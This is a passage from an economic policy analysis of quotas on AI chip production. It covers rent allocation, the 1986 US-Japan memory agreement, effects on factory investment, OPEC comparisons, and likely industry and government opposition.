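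Memory makers depend more heavily on AI, so a quota on finished chips would probably hurt them more. SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and their prices move with the market only within a range agreed with the customer, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*. That range would soften a fall in memory prices but also limit SK Hynix's gain from a rise.

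If regulators instead limited high-bandwidth memory and gave the allowances to the companies that make it, those companies would control the scarce component and could charge chip designers more for it. The unit in which regulators set a quota therefore affects which companies profit from it, as well as how much it slows AI.

The recent history of memory chips also suggests that a concentrated industry may not already hold output near its most profitable level. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominated the DRAM market in 2023, as they do now, but demand had collapsed after the pandemic and they had made far too much. SK Hynix lost about 7.7 trillion won that year. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of 83 trillion won.

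All three companies cut production in response to the slump. Samsung was the last to do so, announcing its cut in April 2023 after its quarterly operating profit had fallen by about 96%. Memory prices began to recover later that year, and SK Hynix made an operating profit again in the fourth quarter. Demand for AI memory was rising at the same time, so the cuts explain only part of the recovery. The three companies had failed to prevent a glut and cut output only after heavy losses, some of which a quota on memory could have prevented.

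### Factory capacity or the companies' choice

In a slump, chipmakers choose to produce less than they could. For most of 2026, by contrast, factory capacity limited production. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply and that it was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

The company was no less confident in October. It had checked its customers' plans against their finances, their progress in building data centres and the available electricity, and still found that demand exceeded supply. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. Wei also said TSMC did not want to leave business to others, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会*. These are a seller's statements to investors, but Nvidia's growing commitments to suppliers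 also suggest that designers want more chips than they can get.

That weakens Sastry and colleagues' argument about the chip designers, who aren't holding output down by choice. It weakens their argument about TSMC and the memory makers less, because those companies' present capacity reflects decisions they made several years ago. A foundry that builds cautiously gets some of the benefits of a quota without a law. But few people foresaw how fast demand for AI would grow, so a mistaken forecast explains today's shortage better than a plan to restrict output does.

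Producers may have little to gain from a quota if a shortage of factory capacity already limits their output. Suppose the monopolist in the example can make only 30 chips, which it sells at 70 for a profit of 1,500. A quota of 25 would raise the price to 75 but lower the profit to 1,375. A quota could also lower the profits of several rivals if limited capacity already kept their total output below the most profitable level.

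However, chipmakers don't always charge as much as buyers would pay, as TSMC's rationing in the 2025–26 shortage showed. If the producer with 30 chips charged 60 for each, it would earn 1,200 and some buyers would get no chips. A quota of 25 would then raise its profit to 1,375 if it charged 75, but reduce it to 1,000 if it kept the price at 60. Companies that hold prices down to keep their customers' goodwill might find it easier to raise them if they could blame a law.

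Investors don't seem to expect such a gain. 박 reports that Asian chip shares fell sharply in October 2026, when calls to slow AI development added to doubts about whether AI companies could keep paying for so much infrastructure. Fear of higher interest rates also contributed, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of a slowdown alone. Investors were also worried about weaker demand, whereas a quota would restrict supply and leave demand strong.

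The shortage may not last. SK Hynix expects memory to stay scarce through 2030, but the server rental market had already weakened by late November. If new factories catch up with demand, chipmakers will again have to choose between holding back output and letting prices fall. A quota would be worth much more to them then than now, especially to memory makers.

### Who keeps the quota rent

The calculations so far assume that producers receive their allowances free. With a quota of 40 in the worked example, each chip costs 20 to make and sells for 60. The quota rent is therefore 40 per chip, or 1,600 in total, and producers keep all of it because their allowances are free.

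An auction could transfer the whole amount to the state. A firm that can make a chip for 20 and sell it for 60 would pay up to 40 for an allowance, and competitive bidding would push the price close to that. The two rivals, who earned 1,422 without a quota, would then earn almost nothing. If they received the allowances free, they would earn 178 more than without a quota, although output and chip prices would be the same as with an auction.

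The auction takes so much because it takes profit that firms were already making as well as profit created by the quota. Regulators could combine the two methods, but to leave the two rivals no worse off than before, they would have to give them 89% of the allowances free and could auction only 11%. With three rivals they could auction 25%, and with a monopolist none. A government can collect less rent without cutting firms' profits when those firms had more market power to begin with.

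An auction with few bidders might also raise less than these figures suggest. Two companies might both bid cautiously, and a sole bidder would offer almost nothing unless the government set a minimum price. Nvidia could keep some profit even in a competitive auction if its chips were better than its rivals'. Suppose the next-best designer had to spend 30 to make a chip worth 60. It would bid at most 30 for an allowance, so a company with costs of 20 would keep about 10 on each chip.

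Free allowances would be very valuable at today's prices. If a quota halved Nvidia's output and e were 1, the company's gross profit would be about $101 billion a quarter, most of which an auction could in principle collect. Nvidia might tolerate a quota if it expected to keep that money, but it would almost certainly oppose one that auctioned the allowances. The choice matters much less to suppliers without allowances, because they sell fewer components either way.

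### The US–Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986

The closest precedent for a limit on chip output is an agreement on memory chips between the United States and Japan. Japanese companies dominated the DRAM market by the early 1980s. During a slump in 1985, American producers accused them of dumping, or selling abroad below a fair price. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, doubts that the Japanese firms were selling at a loss. The US Commerce Department had verified profit figures for only one of them, and that company had made more than the 8% that American law treated as a normal profit.

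Faced with heavy import duties, Japan agreed in July 1986 to end the alleged dumping. Each Japanese company had to report its costs, and the Commerce Department used them to calculate a minimum price for that company's chips every quarter. The department based the first price floors on old production data. By late September, the American price of a 256K DRAM, then a common memory chip, had almost doubled. Prices came down when the next quarter's floors took effect.

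The agreement contained no production quota, but Japan's trade ministry, MITI, found that it could raise prices only by reducing supply. It published forecasts that served as production targets, and in February 1987 it advised companies to cut output by 10%. MITI had no legal power to enforce these targets, but it could delay export licences for companies that ignored them.

Companies evaded the controls at first, and chips remained cheaper in Asia than in the United States. Irwin recounts stories of traders flying chips to Canada or Mexico and smuggling them into the United States by car. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer more than $40,000 per trip if the price gap was around $2. In April 1987, President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics, partly because dumping had continued in other countries. Japanese companies then followed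 MITI's guidance more closely.

The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when it would normally have been falling. If the 10% cut had caused the whole 59% increase, e would have been only about 0.23. But Irwin also blames a surge in demand from computer makers and how MITI's controls affected companies' decisions about new capacity. A fairly small cut can therefore produce a severe shortage if a boom follows.

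Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the agreement's price floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory producers, about 90% of which were Japanese. Market analysts put the Japanese producers' 1988 profits on the newer 1M DRAM alone at $1.2 billion. The few American companies still making DRAMs gained too. DRAMs brought in as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years.

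Computer makers and other buyers paid for this. Bartl (2015) claims in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* that the agreement crippled the American electronics industry. Rough estimates by Hufbauer and Elliott, which Irwin cites, suggest that buyers lost $1.2 billion, while American producers gained $260 million and foreign producers $835 million. On these figures, more than 90% of what buyers lost went to chipmakers, mostly foreign ones. The American government, which negotiated the agreement, collected none of the quota rent. Another rough estimate suggests that computer manufacturing lost one job for every job the agreement saved in DRAM production.

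Baldwin adds that the price floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese electronics companies could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign rivals. A compute quota applied at the factory would avoid this problem because it would limit supply to every country. Baldwin also criticises the floor for not accounting for the learning curve, the fall in production costs as a manufacturer gains experience. A quota could slow that learning too, since companies would make fewer chips.

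Companies may also have learned from the agreement how to limit output on their own. Flamm (1993) examined the claim that Japanese producers could collude once they controlled the market, at significant cost to the American economy. Irwin quotes Flamm's observation that before 1986, Japanese companies seemed to have coordinated output limits successfully only after officials and politicians became involved. MITI intervened less from 1989, but American DRAM prices stayed well above the estimated price floors. Irwin sees evidence that the trade restrictions had made it easier for companies to restrain competition without an explicit agreement. If a compute quota had the same effect, chip prices might stay high after it ended.

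This precedent fits memory makers better than Nvidia. Irwin describes the DRAM market of the 1980s as close to perfect competition, because different companies' chips were almost interchangeable. Firms in such a market can gain a lot from an output limit, as the worked example shows. The agreement also set price floors for EPROMs, another type of memory chip, but their prices did not jump in 1988. Several American companies still made EPROMs, and Japanese producers had a much smaller share of that market. A quota that covered only some AI chip producers would similarly have less effect on prices.

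The European Community complained that the controls raised prices for European buyers, and in 1988 a panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of prices on exports to other countries violated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Japan stopped the monitoring, and Japan and the United States dropped the price floors when they renegotiated their agreement in 1991. The panel based its ruling on an article about restrictions on imports and exports, so a limit on a factory's total output might be easier to defend than a limit on exports alone.

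By then, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai had entered the market. The agreement did not cover South Korean companies, and Irwin finds that high DRAM prices sped up their entry. Samsung later became the world's largest memory maker, while Hyundai's chip business absorbed Goldstar's and became what is now SK Hynix. A compute quota could give Huawei a similar opportunity if China did not join.

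## What a quota does to investment in chip factories

High memory prices in the late 1980s encouraged South Korean companies to build chip factories. High prices under a compute quota might not encourage the companies it covered to build, because a new factory is of little use to a company that isn't allowed to produce more chips.

### The decision to build

A factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. TSMC's C.C. Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), enough for at least four factories, including packaging plants, or up to $25 billion each. Construction takes two to four years, sometimes longer, according to CNAS, or three to five according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Wei allows five to seven years to go from developing a new generation of manufacturing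 technology to making chips in volume.

The owner spends most of this money before the factory sells a single chip, and can't recover it if orders fall short. The factory therefore has to run nearly full to pay for itself. As an illustration, suppose a factory costs $20 billion and at full use earns $5 billion a year, after running costs, for seven years. Money earned later is worth less than money today, so the owner discounts future earnings by 10% a year. Their present value is

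5 × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … + 1/1.1⁷) = $24.3 billion

The factory is worth $4.3 billion more than it cost. If a quota idles a quarter of its capacity and earnings fall in proportion, the present value drops to $18.3 billion and the owner loses $1.7 billion. The owner breaks even at 82% use. Earnings would probably fall faster than output, though, because a partly idle factory still needs most of its staff and maintenance.

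The possibility of a quota can have the same effect. A quota that cut the factory's use to 60% would reduce its value to $14.6 billion. If there is an even chance of such a quota, the factory's average value is $19.5 billion, slightly less than its cost, so the company has no reason to build it.

The company could also wait. Suppose it will know within a year whether the quota is coming. Waiting lets it avoid the loss if the quota comes, and delays its $4.3 billion gain by a year if it doesn't. In this example, waiting is better if the chance of a quota exceeds about 7%. Serious debate about a quota could therefore slow construction well before any government adopted one. A company has less reason to wait during a shortage, when it may lose customers to a rival by delaying.

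The example slightly overstates the return on the investment because it treats the $20 billion as a single payment on opening day. If the company paid in three equal instalments, three, two and one years before opening, the cost including a 10% annual return would be about $24.3 billion, and the factory would barely break even at full capacity.

TSMC's own factories can run further below capacity and still make a profit. CNAS reports that its 3-nanometre production lines ran at only about 70% of capacity in early 2025, yet the company's operating margin for the year was 50.8%. The next table therefore adds a more profitable factory, which costs the same but earns $8 billion a year at full capacity.

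| Capacity in use | Gain or loss if full use earns $5 billion a year | Gain or loss if full use earns $8 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +$4.3 billion | +$18.9 billion |
| 75% | −$1.7 billion | +$9.2 billion |
| 60% | −$5.4 billion | +$3.4 billion |
| 50% | −$7.8 billion | −$0.5 billion |

A mild quota might not turn TSMC's most profitable projects into losses, but one that idled half of a factory would.

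### Why investment falls more than output

Companies build new factories mainly to increase production, so a quota that slows growth cuts investment by a larger percentage than it cuts output. In the running example, manufacturers would have raised output from 100 units to 250 in the first year without a quota. If the quota allows 30% growth, output is 130, or 48% lower than it would have been. But manufacturers need to add capacity for only 30 units instead of 150, an 80% cut.

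Better chip designs further reduce the need for new capacity. Computing power per chip has risen by about 60% a year, so a factory can supply more computing power without making more chips. If that trend continues, the number of AI chips that factories must make will change as follows.

| Quota | Change in the number of chips from one year to the next |
|---|---|
| None (computing power grows 2.5 times) | +56% |
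| Twice as much computing power each year | +25% |
| Number of chips frozen | 0% |
| 30% more computing power each year | −19% |
| Computing power frozen | −38% |

Under the last two quotas, the industry would need less capacity for AI chips every year. If the $20 billion factory made only AI chips, started at full capacity and then produced 38% less each year, its present value would be about $10.3 billion, roughly half of what it cost.

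These figures probably overstate the decline, because some of the gain in computing power comes from putting more silicon and memory into each chip. For example, Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the H200. Chipmakers would also keep buying equipment for newer manufacturing technology, because phones and ordinary computers use it too.

### Whether higher prices could pay for new factories

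A quota raises prices, which could make up for idle capacity. The factory breaks even at 75% use if its earnings per chip rise by about 10%, and at 60% use if they rise by about 37%. A quota could easily produce increases of this size. For example, if the price elasticity of demand is 1, a quota that cuts output by a quarter raises the price of a finished chip by a third.

But the factory owner has to receive that money, and most of it goes to chip designers if they hold the production allowances, or to the government if it auctions them.

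Even when the factory owner keeps the rent from the quota, that rent does more to protect old factories than to encourage new ones. A company earns the rent through its allowances to produce chips, so if it has allowances for only one factory's output, a second factory earns it no extra rent. The company would still build to replace a worn-out factory or to cut its costs, but not to expand.

Regulators could change this by giving out allowances in proportion to capacity, but companies might then build factories just to get allowances. Suppose two companies each own one factory and the quota allows 1.5 factories' worth of output, so each factory runs at 75% of capacity. If one company builds a second factory, it has two thirds of the total capacity and may produce a full factory's worth. If the other company follows, each is back to three quarters of a factory's output, spread across two factories.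 Together they have spent another $40 billion without producing any more chips. Allocating allowances by past output or by auction avoids that waste.

### What chipmakers have spent

Even without a quota, chipmakers have held back investment because they feared that demand would not last. According to CNAS, TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on factories and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off a boom in AI chips.

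Chipmakers had recently lost money by building too much capacity. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled their chip orders, then couldn't get enough chips when sales recovered. Many customers placed duplicate orders to be safe. Chipmakers built capacity to meet this apparent demand, some of which turned out not to exist. Memory companies had been through many such cycles. Their industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and repeated gluts helped reduce that number to three.

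Figures in *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) imply that TSMC spent about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022 and about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. Spending rose to $40.9 billion in 2025. When an analyst asked whether AI demand would last, Wei said he was "very nervous" and that a careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. In July, he said that each customer tells the truth as it sees it but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC doesn't simply add up its customers' forecasts.

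TSMC is nonetheless building faster than ever. It began 2026 with a capital budget of $52–56 billion and raised it in July to $60–64 billion. In October it kept that budget and raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). 张 reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, and that analysts expect it to spend $75–90 billion in 2027.

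Memory makers have also increased their spending. Asian foundries and memory makers planned to spend $136 billion in 2026, 25% more than the year before, according to a TrendForce report cited by CNAS. According to Epoch AI, memory is so scarce that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines to equip them. Customers would have little reason to do so if a quota prevented them from using the extra memory.

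A quota adopted now would not stop all of these projects. Once a company has spent $15 billion of the $20 billion in the example, finishing the factory costs only another $5 billion. That is worth spending even if the factory runs at 60% of capacity, because its earnings would still be worth $14.6 billion. Capacity would therefore keep growing for a few years after the quota began, and some new factories would open partly idle. Companies can more easily drop projects they have not started building. TSMC's plans for Arizona now total $265 billion, but Wei said in July that the schedule would depend on the market.

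### Which factories would lose most

A quota on AI chips would most affect packaging plants and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production, because AI chips use nearly all of their output. It would affect wafer lines for advanced processors less, since they mostly make chips for other products.

Memory involves far more money than packaging. Epoch AI estimates that HBM accounted for 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024, while packaging accounted for 15%. TSMC devotes only 10–20% of its capital budget, or $6–13 billion in 2026, to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined.

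Packaging capacity is also fairly quick to rebuild. According to industry estimates used by Epoch AI, TSMC's advanced packaging output rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. That is nearly a fivefold increase in less time than many wafer factories take to build. But demand grew just as fast, and in July 2026 Wei said packaging supply was so tight that it limited customers' growth.

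Lost investment in memory would be harder to make up. HBM stacks are made of ordinary DRAM chips, so a memory maker could use most of its equipment to make memory for phones and laptops instead. But HBM uses far more wafers per gigabyte, so even a modest switch would add a lot of ordinary memory to the market and lower its price, leaving memory makers little reason to build factories. The amount of memory that fits on each wafer has barely improved in a decade, according to CNAS, so any later expansion would depend on new factories.

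A quota that froze AI chip output would affect a minority of the wafers TSMC makes today, but it would remove most of the growth that TSMC is building for. TSMC could find other uses for many of its existing wafer lines. It already converts equipment from its 5-nanometre generation to make 3-nanometre chips, and moves work between several generations. The lines it has yet to build depend more on AI chips. In January, TSMC said AI chips had brought in a high-teens percentage of its $122 billion revenue in 2025. It forecast that revenue from AI chips would grow by a mid-to-high fifties percentage a year until 2029, and total revenue by about 25% a year. On those forecasts, AI chips would supply roughly $100–120 billion of a $150 billion increase in annual revenue between 2025 and 2029.

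Phone sales probably couldn't replace the AI demand lost under a quota. Cheaper memory would help phone sales recover, but the increase would have to be enormous.

### How fast capacity could grow without a quota

The effect of lost investment depends on how much the industry would otherwise have built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that chip production will allow the largest training runs to keep growing at their current rate until 2030 if investment continues. A quota could end that investment.

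A shortage of skilled workers may limit the growth of chip production in the longer run. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, conclude that this shortage makes it unlikely that manufacturing growth alone will bring cumulative compute above 10³⁶ operations by 2034, though they still consider a large expansion plausible.

Their ceiling is about 200 times the roughly 5 × 10³³ operations that all AI chips together would have performed by the end of 2034. This estimate assumes that sales of computing power keep growing 2.5 times a year and that every chip runs continuously at its peak 8-bit speed. On this rough comparison, a shortage of skilled workers wouldn't hold the industry below its current growth rate, but a freeze would do so in its first year.

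The finding about workers matters more after a quota ends. Engineers who had spent several years without a new factory to build might have left the industry or retired, and companies would have to train replacements before they could expand again.

### Oil quotas as a test

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set output quotas for its members since the 1980s, and now does so with other producers in a group called OPEC+. Such quotas can leave a lot of capacity idle. In early 2024, Saudi Arabia could pump about 12 million barrels of oil a day but was producing about 9 million. That January, the government told the state oil company to abandon a plan to expand capacity to 13 million. The energy minister attributed the decision to the shift away from fossil fuels, but with about a quarter of its capacity unused, the country also had little reason to pay for more.

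The United Arab Emirates (UAE) chose to expand its oil production capacity and then left OPEC on 1 May 2026, after 59 years as a member. It said that it wanted to give priority to the expansion, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit*, observes that the decision shocked markets, although years of growing tension had pointed to it.

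By September, the UAE was pumping 3.9 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than the quota it would have had in May, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). Oil producers need years to develop new fields, so most of the increase probably came from existing capacity. If so, the quota would have idled at least 12% of the country's capacity. The International Energy Agency's higher estimate of September output, 4.4 million barrels a day, implies more than 20%. The year was unusual, because the war with Iran had driven up prices and disrupted other producers in the region. The UAE's national oil company also disputes some of the data.

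It is less clear whether linking quotas to capacity makes countries build too much. OPEC+ calculates each member's quota from a baseline, an agreed reference level of production. In 2021, the UAE argued that its baseline ignored the capacity it had added, and held up a deal until the other members raised it. Its investment thus won it a larger quota. But the UAE later left the group to pump more oil, which suggests that it had wanted to use the added capacity, not just bargain with it.

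When quotas depend on capacity or reserves, producers can also exaggerate what they have. In the 1980s, when OPEC was considering oil reserves as a basis for quotas, several members sharply raised their reported reserves without announcing matching discoveries. Regulators who based chip quotas on capacity would need to inspect factories rather than rely on companies' own figures.

The producer with the most unused capacity gains the most by leaving, and its departure weakens the limit for everyone else. OPEC's share of world crude output could fall from 35% to 31% without the UAE, according to US government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). Three months after the UAE left, Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) found the alliance surprisingly capable of acting together, though its conflict over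 quotas continued. Under an international compute quota, countries that had just paid for new chip factories would be the most tempted to leave.

Idle capacity costs a chipmaker more than it costs an oil producer. Oil left in the ground can still be sold ten years later, but a chip factory becomes outdated whether or not it runs, so its owner never recovers the years it sits idle. That should make chip companies even less willing than oil producers to build capacity they may not be allowed to use.

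### Whether lost capacity is a cost

Sastry and colleagues count lower investment among the drawbacks of a quota because a government may later want more compute. In the running example, suppose regulators freeze output at 100 units for four years and then lift the quota. If output immediately starts growing 2.5 times a year again, AI progress seven years after the freeze began is about 3.8 years behind where it would have been without the quota. If companies have stopped building factories and need three years to open new ones, output stays at 100 units for those three years and the gap is about 5.2 years. Both figures assume that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. The gap would probably be smaller at first, because companies would finish the factories already under construction.

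Others would welcome this extra delay. A proposal from April 2026 would go much further than a quota and dismantle the compute supply chain, removing existing AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay owners to hand in their chips, with a premium for chips that officials had lost track of. An international agreement would let countries check on one another. It might also require them to monitor people who had worked in the industry, in case they tried to restart it in secret.

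The argument for such drastic action is that the alternatives could be worse. If dangerous AI became cheaper every year, governments might gradually turn to mass surveillance to control it. If a disaster surprised them, they might bomb data centres and risk a world war. Removing the hardware early would avoid both. Waiting would make dismantling less effective, according to the proposal, because more chips and more chipmaking knowledge would spread.

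It underestimates the damage to other products. It suggests consumers would give up little besides AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. But most advanced wafers in 2025 went into products other than AI chips. Closing the most advanced factories would force phone and computer makers back to older, less efficient chips, which only a limited number of factories make. Compensation would also be expensive, since TSMC alone spent $167 billion on factories and equipment from 2021 to 2025.

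Lost capacity has some value even if a quota doesn't go that far. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the processors for AI chips only about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship. If a quota had halved output but left the factories standing, the industry could therefore return to full production within months of the quota's collapse. If the factories didn't exist, the scarcity would outlast the quota by several years.

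Which of these views is right depends on how the quota ends. If it ends because researchers have made AI safe enough, the shortage of factories needlessly delays AI's benefits. If it ends because governments lose interest or give in to lobbying, the shortage still gives researchers time to work on safety after the quota is gone.

The most dangerous case is a quota that fails because an outside producer has caught up. In the earlier example with outsiders, the outsiders made 96 units in the fourth year and the producers under the quota made 94. If the outsiders kept doubling their output every year while the other producers spent three years building factories, the outsiders would make 1,344 units in that time and the others only 282. Huawei would struggle to sustain such growth without foreign equipment, but a government that feared it would have good reason to want some spare capacity. A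 compute reserve would preserve more spare capacity than a quota, because the reserve would pay chipmakers for everything they produced.

### Factories and fast AI progress

A quota's effect on factory investment may come too slowly to matter. One argument in the debate over American chip policy is that decisions about factories affect chip supply over the next decade but have little effect before 2028. TSMC, for example, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there only in the last quarter of 2024. If AI advances very quickly, it will run on chips from factories that already exist or are nearly finished.

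The objection applies to the quota's effect on investment but much less to its effect on output. A factory started in 2027 would probably not make a chip before 2029 or 2030. If AI takes off before then, preventing the factory's construction does no harm and gains no time. Limiting production at existing factories, however, reduces the supply of chips within months. A reply in the same debate estimated that export controls on chips affect a rival's AI models after about two years, and controls on chipmaking equipment after about five.

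The effect on investment therefore matters most if AI takes more than about five years to become dangerous. Even then, the size of the effect depends on how long factories take to build. In Plan A, AI and robots drive the rapid growth of compute. If they also shortened construction to a year, a government could quickly rebuild the capacity that Sastry and colleagues worry about losing. The lasting scarcity that the dismantling proposal is meant to create would be just as easy to undo.

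## Who would oppose a quota and who might support it

Chipmakers would probably lead the opposition to a quota, even though a loose one with free production allowances could raise their profits. No chipmaker has faced a real production quota, so the best guide to their reaction is how they fought limits on the number of chips they could export.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, by Hmaidi and Chang, describes the rule's three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy American AI chips without limit, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. The remaining 120 or so countries received quotas.

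The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The default limit for each middle-tier country was 790 million, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). That equals about 50,000 H100s. Countries that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could receive up to twice as much, according to a version of the analysis on the legal site Mondaq.

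The default limits for 120 countries added up to about 6 million H100-equivalents, while chip designers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. The limits also had large exemptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for approved data-centre operators did not count towards a country's limit. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s were exempt too. Hmaidi and Chang thought the national quotas were high enough to make little difference in the short run.

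The White House (2025) intended the rule to make the world's AI run "on American rails" and to keep the technology from hostile governments, not to slow AI. Nvidia could still sell chips to a data centre in Texas if it couldn't sell them to Poland.

The industry nevertheless fought it hard. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against it before its release (Fortune, 2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking equipment, wrote to Biden to object, according to Virtualization Review (2025). So did a technology trade group whose members include AMD, Amazon, Google and TSMC, as heise online's *New export restrictions* reported. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" that would weaken American competitiveness and restrict technology already found in gaming computers.

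Nvidia had a lot of foreign business to protect. According to American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*, 53% of its 2024 revenue came from outside the United States. But if it fought this hard against a limit with so many exemptions, it would probably fight harder against a cap on everything it makes.

The comparison is imperfect because an export limit cuts a chipmaker off from some customers without making chips scarcer for the rest. A production quota would raise the price of every chip, so a company that expected free allowances might bargain over its share instead of opposing the quota outright. Equipment makers have no such reason to compromise, because they would sell fewer machines and receive none of the quota rent.

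Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. Hmaidi and Chang had expected President Trump to keep the rule because it suited his "America first" approach. Their mistake shows that a government's general outlook can be a poor guide to its position on chip limits.

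Lobbying was probably only one reason for the withdrawal. The rule had also angered allies by placing ten members of the European Union in the top tier and the other 17 in the middle one. A cloud company serving Austria, for example, would have had a reason to build in Germany rather than Austria. Countries without chip factories would have a similar complaint about a production quota if richer buyers took most of the supply.

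### Later fights over exports

The GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan proposal from 2025, would have required chipmakers seeking an export licence to certify that no American customer was waiting for the same chips. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, argued that this would shift sales to foreign competitors and add paperwork without making chips affordable for start-ups.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the GAIN AI Act would do more harm than the AI Diffusion Rule. Microsoft, which had opposed that rule, supported the act, and Amazon reportedly did so in private. Their support made commercial sense because the rule restricted where cloud companies could build, while the act would have moved them ahead of foreign buyers in the queue. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law in December 2025.

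The January 2026 rule that opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China capped Chinese purchases of a chip at half of what the company sold to American customers. Nvidia had welcomed the decision to allow these sales, because the alternative was to sell almost nothing. A company's attitude to a limit depends on what it expects otherwise, so chipmakers might accept a loose quota if they feared a ban on advanced AI. The H200 limit has barely been tested in practice, as the licensed chips still weren't moving in September 2026, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

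Nvidia spent little on lobbying until recently. It reported spending $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with about $24 million by Meta, and several million dollars in 2025. At the latest quarterly rate, Nvidia makes $10 million in gross profit about every 15 minutes. Its lobbying spending so far is therefore a poor measure of how much it could spend on resistance if a law threatened its main business.

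The industry's most common argument is that foreign rivals will take any sales American companies lose. This argument would be weaker against a quota applied at TSMC and the memory makers, because the quota would limit AMD, Google and Nvidia alike. Chipmakers would then have to base the argument on China, where Huawei and other producers might stay outside the quota.

### Nvidia's response to calls for a slowdown

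On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huang had already opposed a slowdown, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

Huang's position had hardened over the previous weeks. In August he said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In September he told CBS there was no chance that AI would end the world by 2030. He called the warnings irresponsible and suggested that the people making them had ulterior motives.

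Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang does not dismiss safety altogether. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him as saying that "we should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He treats safety as an engineering problem and wants governments to enforce existing laws before writing new ones. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reports that he argued a few days later that "we have to shut the labs down" if they insist that they can't control their products.

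That remark places the whole burden on the companies that build AI models. A quota would shift it to Nvidia and its suppliers. Huang may sincerely believe the danger is small, but his views also closely fit his company's interests, so they would be hard to change with evidence that AI labs need more time.

### Governments that pay for chip factories

Governments are spending money to increase the chip production that a quota would limit. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing, and Congress later raised the accompanying tax credit from 25% to 35%. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have their own programmes.

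A quota on AI chips would affect some of the subsidised factories much more than others.

| Government | Example of support | Effect of an AI chip quota |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's factories in Arizona | Large, because the site makes processors for Nvidia |
| South Korea | Tax credit of 20% for large chipmakers' investments | Large, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM |
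| Taiwan | Tax credit of 25% for chip research | Large, because TSMC makes nearly all AI chips |
| Japan | Up to ¥1.2 trillion for TSMC's factories in Kumamoto | Small for the first factory, which makes older types of chip |
| European Union | €5 billion from Germany for a TSMC-led factory in Dresden | Small, because it will mainly supply carmakers and industry |

European governments could therefore support a quota without undermining much of what they have paid for. South Korea and Taiwan would find it far harder to support one, and a quota can't work without them. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, so it would lose dividends as well as tax revenue if TSMC's profits fell.

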